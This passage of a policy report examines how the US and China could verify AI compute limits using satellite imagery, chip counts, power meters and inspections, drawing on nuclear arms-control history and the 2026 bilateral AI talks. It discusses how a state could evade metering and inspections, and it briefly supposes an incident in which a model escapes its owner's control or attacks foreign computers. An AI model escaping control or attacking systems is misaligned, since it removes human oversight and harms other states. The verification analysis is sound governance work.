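The first class depends more on the state's cooperation than it seems to. Wasil and colleagues warn that a determined state could stop employees from contacting inspectors. They suggest regular in-person interviews as a remedy, but these would need the state's permission. Money might still persuade a few people to talk. The American securities regulator pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties that follow from their information, and three of them earned $83 million in one case. But an engineer at a secret Chinese or American site would risk much more than a job.

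Baker and colleagues divide the verifier's task into checks on declared and undeclared computing. For declared computing, the verifier has to check that models and outputs came from the declared work and that the models have the required properties. For undeclared computing, it has to check that known data centers have no unexplained activity and that no hidden ones exist. Satellites help a lot in the search for hidden data centers, a little in accounting for activity at known ones, and not at all in the checks on models.

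Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification: security features built into chips, taps on the network between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence activities. In a full version, each layer could verify compliance by itself, so a state that defeated one could still be caught by the others. The last three could start soonest because they need no new technology. The first three could give much firmer evidence about what the chips are doing, but Baker and colleagues expect that cheaters could get around them until research makes substantial progress.

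The next table applies these methods to claims that a state might make about its AI program.

| Claim | From outside | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| This campus opened in June | Usually within a month or two | Utility records or a visit |
| It has 150 MW of IT power | Within a factor of 1.4, usually | A meter or a chip count |
| It holds only the chips we listed | No, though sales data may hint at the type | Inspectors who open the racks |
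| Nobody trained a model above the limit there | No | Activity records, checked by repeating some of the work |
| We have no other large sites | Partly | Chip tracking, intelligence and informants |
| This model passed its safety tests | No | A secure test on the same model that the company uses |

Inspectors could start counting chips almost at once. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart describe how inspectors would visit declared data centers, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none were removed. Most other methods in that report need years of development, but giving inspectors access can often make up for technology that doesn't exist yet. Baker roughly estimates that the direct cost of inspecting large data centers would be at or below what states already accept for nuclear safeguards.

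Inspectors can't tell from a chip count how the chips have been used. Wasil and colleagues think inspectors could probably detect a forbidden training run only if the chips kept activity logs. Countries could therefore start verifying a limit on the size of a site with existing tools, but to verify a limit on training they would have to wait for better tools or accept more doubt about compliance.

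### Checking a declaration of 150 megawatts

Suppose China declares that a campus has 150 MW of IT power, and an American analyst also estimates 150 MW from the cooling equipment. The figures agree, but the analyst's margin of error leaves room for a lot of undeclared computing:

- 150 MW × 1.4 = 210 MW
- 210 MW − 150 MW = 60 MW
- 60 MW ÷ 2.1 kilowatts per H100e, the ratio at Huawei's Horinger campus = about 29,000 H100e

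The same 60 MW could power about 71,000 H100 equivalents if the hardware were as efficient as Colossus 2's. The true value falls within the margin only about 80 percent of the time, so the gap could be even larger.

The United States would also have to decide how big a mismatch justifies a visit. Suppose it asks for one whenever its estimate exceeds 210 MW, and its errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. One in ten sites that truthfully declared 150 MW would get a visit. A site that actually had 210 MW would get one only half the time, and a site with 300 MW about nine times in ten. Taking more pictures wouldn't improve these odds much, because an analyst who misjudged an unfamiliar type of chiller would repeat the error with every picture.

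A single inspection would greatly reduce the doubt. If the campus uses Huawei's CloudMatrix racks, it would have about 3,900 of them at 150 MW and about 5,500 at 210 MW, and an inspector could hardly overlook 1,600 extra racks. The inspector would also have to look inside some racks, because a rack of newer chips can do more computing than a rack of the declared ones. If a tenth of the racks held undeclared chips, an inspector who opened 30 at random would have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one of them.

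A meter on the site's power supply would record total facility power, so the analyst would have to allow for a peak PUE between 1.2 and 1.4. An honest site would draw at most 180 to 210 MW. A site with 210 MW of IT power would draw 252 to 294 MW at full load, so any reading well above 210 MW would expose it.

The operator could escape detection by running the larger site at 70 percent of its capacity, which would reduce its power draw to between 176 and 206 MW. But it would then do no more computing than the honest site at full load. Metering therefore limits how much computing the operator does now, while counting chips limits how much it could do if it broke the agreement.

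The table compares the three kinds of evidence. The accuracies for the count and the meter are assumptions. The meter in the last row measures only the computing equipment, which removes the uncertainty about cooling.

| Evidence | Possible IT power (MW) | Room for undeclared computing (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | 107–210 | 29,000 |
| Chip count, accurate to 2 percent | 147–153 | 1,400 |
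| Meter on the IT supply, accurate to 1 percent | 148.5–151.5 | 700 |

Satellites can help close gaps in both methods. An operator could bypass the meter with its own gas turbines or an undeclared power line, and satellites are good at spotting new turbines. The operator could also add racks after inspectors leave, but it couldn't run many of them at full power without more cooling, which satellites may detect.

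When inspectors can make only a few visits, satellite images can also help them choose where to go. Suppose a country declares ten campuses of 150 MW each, but one actually has 210 MW. If inspectors may visit only one campus and choose it at random, they have a 10 percent chance of picking the larger one. If they choose at random among the campuses with an image estimate above 210 MW, or among all ten when no estimate is that high, the chance rises to about 35 percent. That is still poor, but it is more than three times the original chance and requires only ten images.

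### Whether satellites can replace inspections

Satellites can keep monitoring a site after a state stops consenting to inspections. American and Russian inspectors stopped visiting each other's nuclear bases in March 2020 because of the pandemic. The visits never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in the New START treaty in 2023, but both countries could still photograph each other's silos by satellite. An AI agreement could break down just as easily, and a state that had let its own monitoring decline would then know very little about its rival's data centers.

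The case against relying on satellites rests on their political effects as well as on what they can't see. A government that thinks it can already see enough has less reason to make concessions for access, and its domestic opponents can say that inspectors are unnecessary. The government may also settle for an agreement that covers only what satellites can see.

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes a similar case from 1963, when the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismic instruments couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted seven inspections a year. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three. The two sides had other differences too and never agreed on a full ban. The treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests, the kind that needed inspections.

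The United States and the Soviet Union went on testing nuclear weapons underground for decades after the 1963 treaty banned tests everywhere else. The equivalent for AI would be a limit on data centers' power that let companies improve their models as fast as they liked in existing buildings. Such a limit might still be better than nothing, as the treaty was, but governments could mistake it for control over AI progress.

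Nuclear history also offers evidence that outside monitoring can lead to inspections. Baker finds that all the strongest nuclear verification systems followed weaker ones. The two superpowers accepted inspections for intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones, and international safeguards covered only research reactors before expanding to every nuclear facility in a country. So relying on satellites need not prevent later inspections, though it's hard to know whether satellites or better relations helped bring about the nuclear ones.

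If AI changes as much in the next two or three years as many researchers expect, states can't again spend fifteen years getting used to satellites before they discuss inspections. They could shorten the process by starting with visits that reveal little, such as a chip count at a site whose capacity is already public.

The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, rejects the comparison with arms control altogether. It argues that AI is a general-purpose capability and that the competition is an industrial one over computing capacity, chip factories, talent and energy, which counting and capping weapons was never designed to address. This is a serious objection to treating a data center as a kind of missile, but a weaker one to counting data centers, since the institute itself lists computing capacity among the things the two countries are competing for.

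Other obstacles have little to do with how well countries can see each other's data centers. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China won't accept an agreement to pace AI development that would leave it permanently in second place. He wants the United States to be ready to threaten trade "throttling" to get a mutual deal. Even perfect monitoring of both countries wouldn't make an unequal limit acceptable to the weaker one. Daley argues more generally that verification can't create a shared interest in restraint.

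Satellites could replace most inspections for a limit on the size of data center campuses, provided that states set the limit well below the size they fear. States would still need inspections to verify a limit on training or on what models can do.

### What inspectors would learn

Inspections can reveal more than the inspected state agreed to show. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman use this problem to explain why arms control is so rare, and Daley applies their argument to AI. A state needs enough access to judge whether its rival is complying, but that access may also reveal weaknesses the state could exploit in a later crisis or war. If no level of access is both informative enough for one side and safe enough for the other, they won't reach an agreement, even if both would benefit from restraint.

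This argument applies strongly to data centers. An inspector who counts racks also sees the coolant pumps, cable entrances and guards, which a saboteur would want to know about under MAIM. Inspectors might also learn how a company connects its chips, which competitors would like to copy.

Anyone can buy satellite pictures of a campus's substations and chillers, so a state reveals little by declaring where they are. Nearly all countries have agreed to disclose the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union even shared the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. The new risk comes mainly from revealing what is indoors and in the software.

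States can limit that risk through the design of the equipment, such as how often a power meter reports. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, recognizing training reliably took at least two power readings a second. A meter that reported only a daily total would confirm that a site stayed within its declared power but reveal much less about what the company was doing and when. A state that wanted to verify a ban on training would need the faster readings, and its rival would have to decide whether the ban was worth revealing that much.

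Scher and Thiergart favor another option, which is to limit how fast data can move between groups of chips. For instance, a group of 128 chips might have fast internal connections but only a slow link to the outside. The link would be fast enough to send answers to users but far too slow for the chips to take part efficiently in a large training run. Inspectors would need to see the cables to check the limit, but they wouldn't need to see the code.

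Daley warns that such compromises may not last. Better AI could extract more from the same records, so a file that seemed harmless when the agreement began might later reveal trade secrets. States would then want to share less, leaving more uncertainty about compliance. Domestic opponents would use that uncertainty to demand more access. Nobody has tested this sequence, but the first step is plausible because researchers have already learned to recognize AI training from a power signal.

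### A race, a pause and a treaty

How much satellites contribute depends on what states have promised each other. The table compares an open race, a pause in which large data centers shut down, and a treaty that limits training while data centers keep running.

| Setting | What satellites do alone | What reporting adds | What fails first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open race | Show large campuses and roughly when they opened | Chip types, users and plans, when someone chooses to publish them | Knowing what a running site is for |
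| Pause | Show whether large sites still look busy | A list of sites and chips for inspectors to seal | Keeping track of chips that leave the closed halls |
| Treaty | Check declared sites and look for others | A baseline that makes any unlisted large site a violation | Agreement on access |

In an open race, reports are useful but selective, because companies publish what helps them with investors and customers, and officials publish what helps them with voters or superiors. No agreement forbids making false statements or hiding cooling equipment from view. States would still get a fair picture of the largest campuses, as the public record already shows, but they would not learn what the chips there were doing.

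Satellites would be most useful in a pause. According to *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026), by David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, the technical tools aren't ready, so a pause today would probably mean shutting data centers down and relying on means such as inspectors and satellites. It is much easier to verify that a campus is idle than that it is running only permitted work. An idle campus should have still fans and cold turbines on every satellite pass, and the operator would have to explain any activity.

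Satellites might miss a partial shutdown. At a tenth of its capacity, Colossus 2 could still run nearly 150,000 H100e, and thermal satellites are unproven at such low loads. Inspectors could seal the main power switches and read a meter that ought to be close to zero. They would also need to watch the chips, because about 560 Nvidia racks hold 100,000 H100e, and a few dozen trucks could move them to a hidden site between one clear satellite picture and the next.

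A pause that stopped only training would lose most of these advantages, because data centers would still give off heat and satellites couldn't distinguish permitted inference from forbidden training. Better verification tools could therefore make a pause much cheaper by letting data centers turn back on for permitted inference.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes the most ambitious form of treaty, in which a coalition led by the United States and China restricts the scale of AI training and some kinds of research. Daley considers a more modest agreement that requires states to declare large training runs in advance and have them monitored, but sets no cap. Companies would keep records that are hard to alter. A joint secretariat would compare these records with chip inventories and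 request a visit if they didn't match.

A declaration is useful even if it is partly false. If a state has promised to list every data center above a certain size, a satellite picture of an unlisted one is evidence of a violation. The state can still argue about the building's size or purpose, but it has to explain why the building wasn't on the list. Without a declaration, the same picture would show only a data center that nobody had mentioned.

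Access would probably fail first, as the 1963 negotiations and New START suggest. States would argue over how many visits to allow and which rooms to leave out, and a state that wanted to cheat could delay a visit without openly leaving the treaty. Technical problems would come next. Scher and Thiergart note that as methods for training across several sites improve, inspectors might have to monitor data centers with as few as 5,000 chips. More efficient algorithms would also let companies do more with training runs below the limit.

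Daley's warning-only agreement has the best chance while both countries expect the race to continue, because it requires neither to stop. It gives the least protection if one of them expects a small lead to become permanent. The leader would then lose by giving a warning, however many inspectors there were.

### The talks between Washington and Beijing

By late 2026 the United States and China had agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of incidents, but no public account shows them discussing how to verify limits on AI. The talks grew out of a summit in Beijing in May. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow 2026) reported that former American officials saw the talks as a way to learn about China's AI advances, risks and vulnerabilities. That may be a good argument in Washington, but Coe and Vaynman would expect it to make Beijing careful about what it reveals.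 The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* also judged the talks vulnerable to concerns about access and verification.

American companies were pressing for the tools verification would need. amodo reports in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* that on July 28 leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support work on ways to pace the frontier of automated AI development.

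On September 20, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States had proposed to China a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. He said it was very important for the two leading AI powers to move "from opaque to more transparency" (Sedensky, 2026, *Bessent*). According to Sedensky, President Trump had resisted calls to slow AI development because that would help China catch up. The talks did not cover chip export controls (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*).

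President Xi's state visit to Washington that week produced the main result so far. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, to exchange views on risks and benefits, along with a channel for incidents. The Chinese statement described the same dialogue and channel but used the term AI. Both governments expected the next exchange by the end of November. Neither quoted passage mentions data centers, declarations, inspections or any other way to check compliance. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) describes the summit as ending without a formal AI agreement.

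The incident channel is a form of reporting without verification. It could help if one side's model escaped its owner's control or attacked foreign computers, because a prompt warning might prevent the other side from treating an accident as an attack. Satellites could rarely confirm such a warning. A government could also use the channel to ask about an unexpected campus, though neither side has said it is for such questions.

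On November 10, Bessent said the U.S.-China dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and maintain human oversight, according to *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (EconoTimes, 2026). A week later, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that public statements still didn't specify who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

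Trump and Xi met again that month in Shenzhen. Their public positions were far apart, as Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) shows. After returning, Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). By November 28 neither side had explained how the agreement would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). The agreement would be extremely difficult to verify, because a satellite can't show whether an officer made a decision or merely approved a machine's recommendation.

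Independent researchers have gone further than the governments. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published by an international group on November 24, examines how the two countries could turn AI governance goals into specific claims that each can check. It covers verification through oversight, technical proofs and infrastructure, and concludes that some mechanisms are more mature than others and that they need testing with the authorities and companies that would use them. One inexpensive test would be for each country to declare the IT power of one well-known campus, let the other estimate it from satellite images, and then allow a visit to count the racks.
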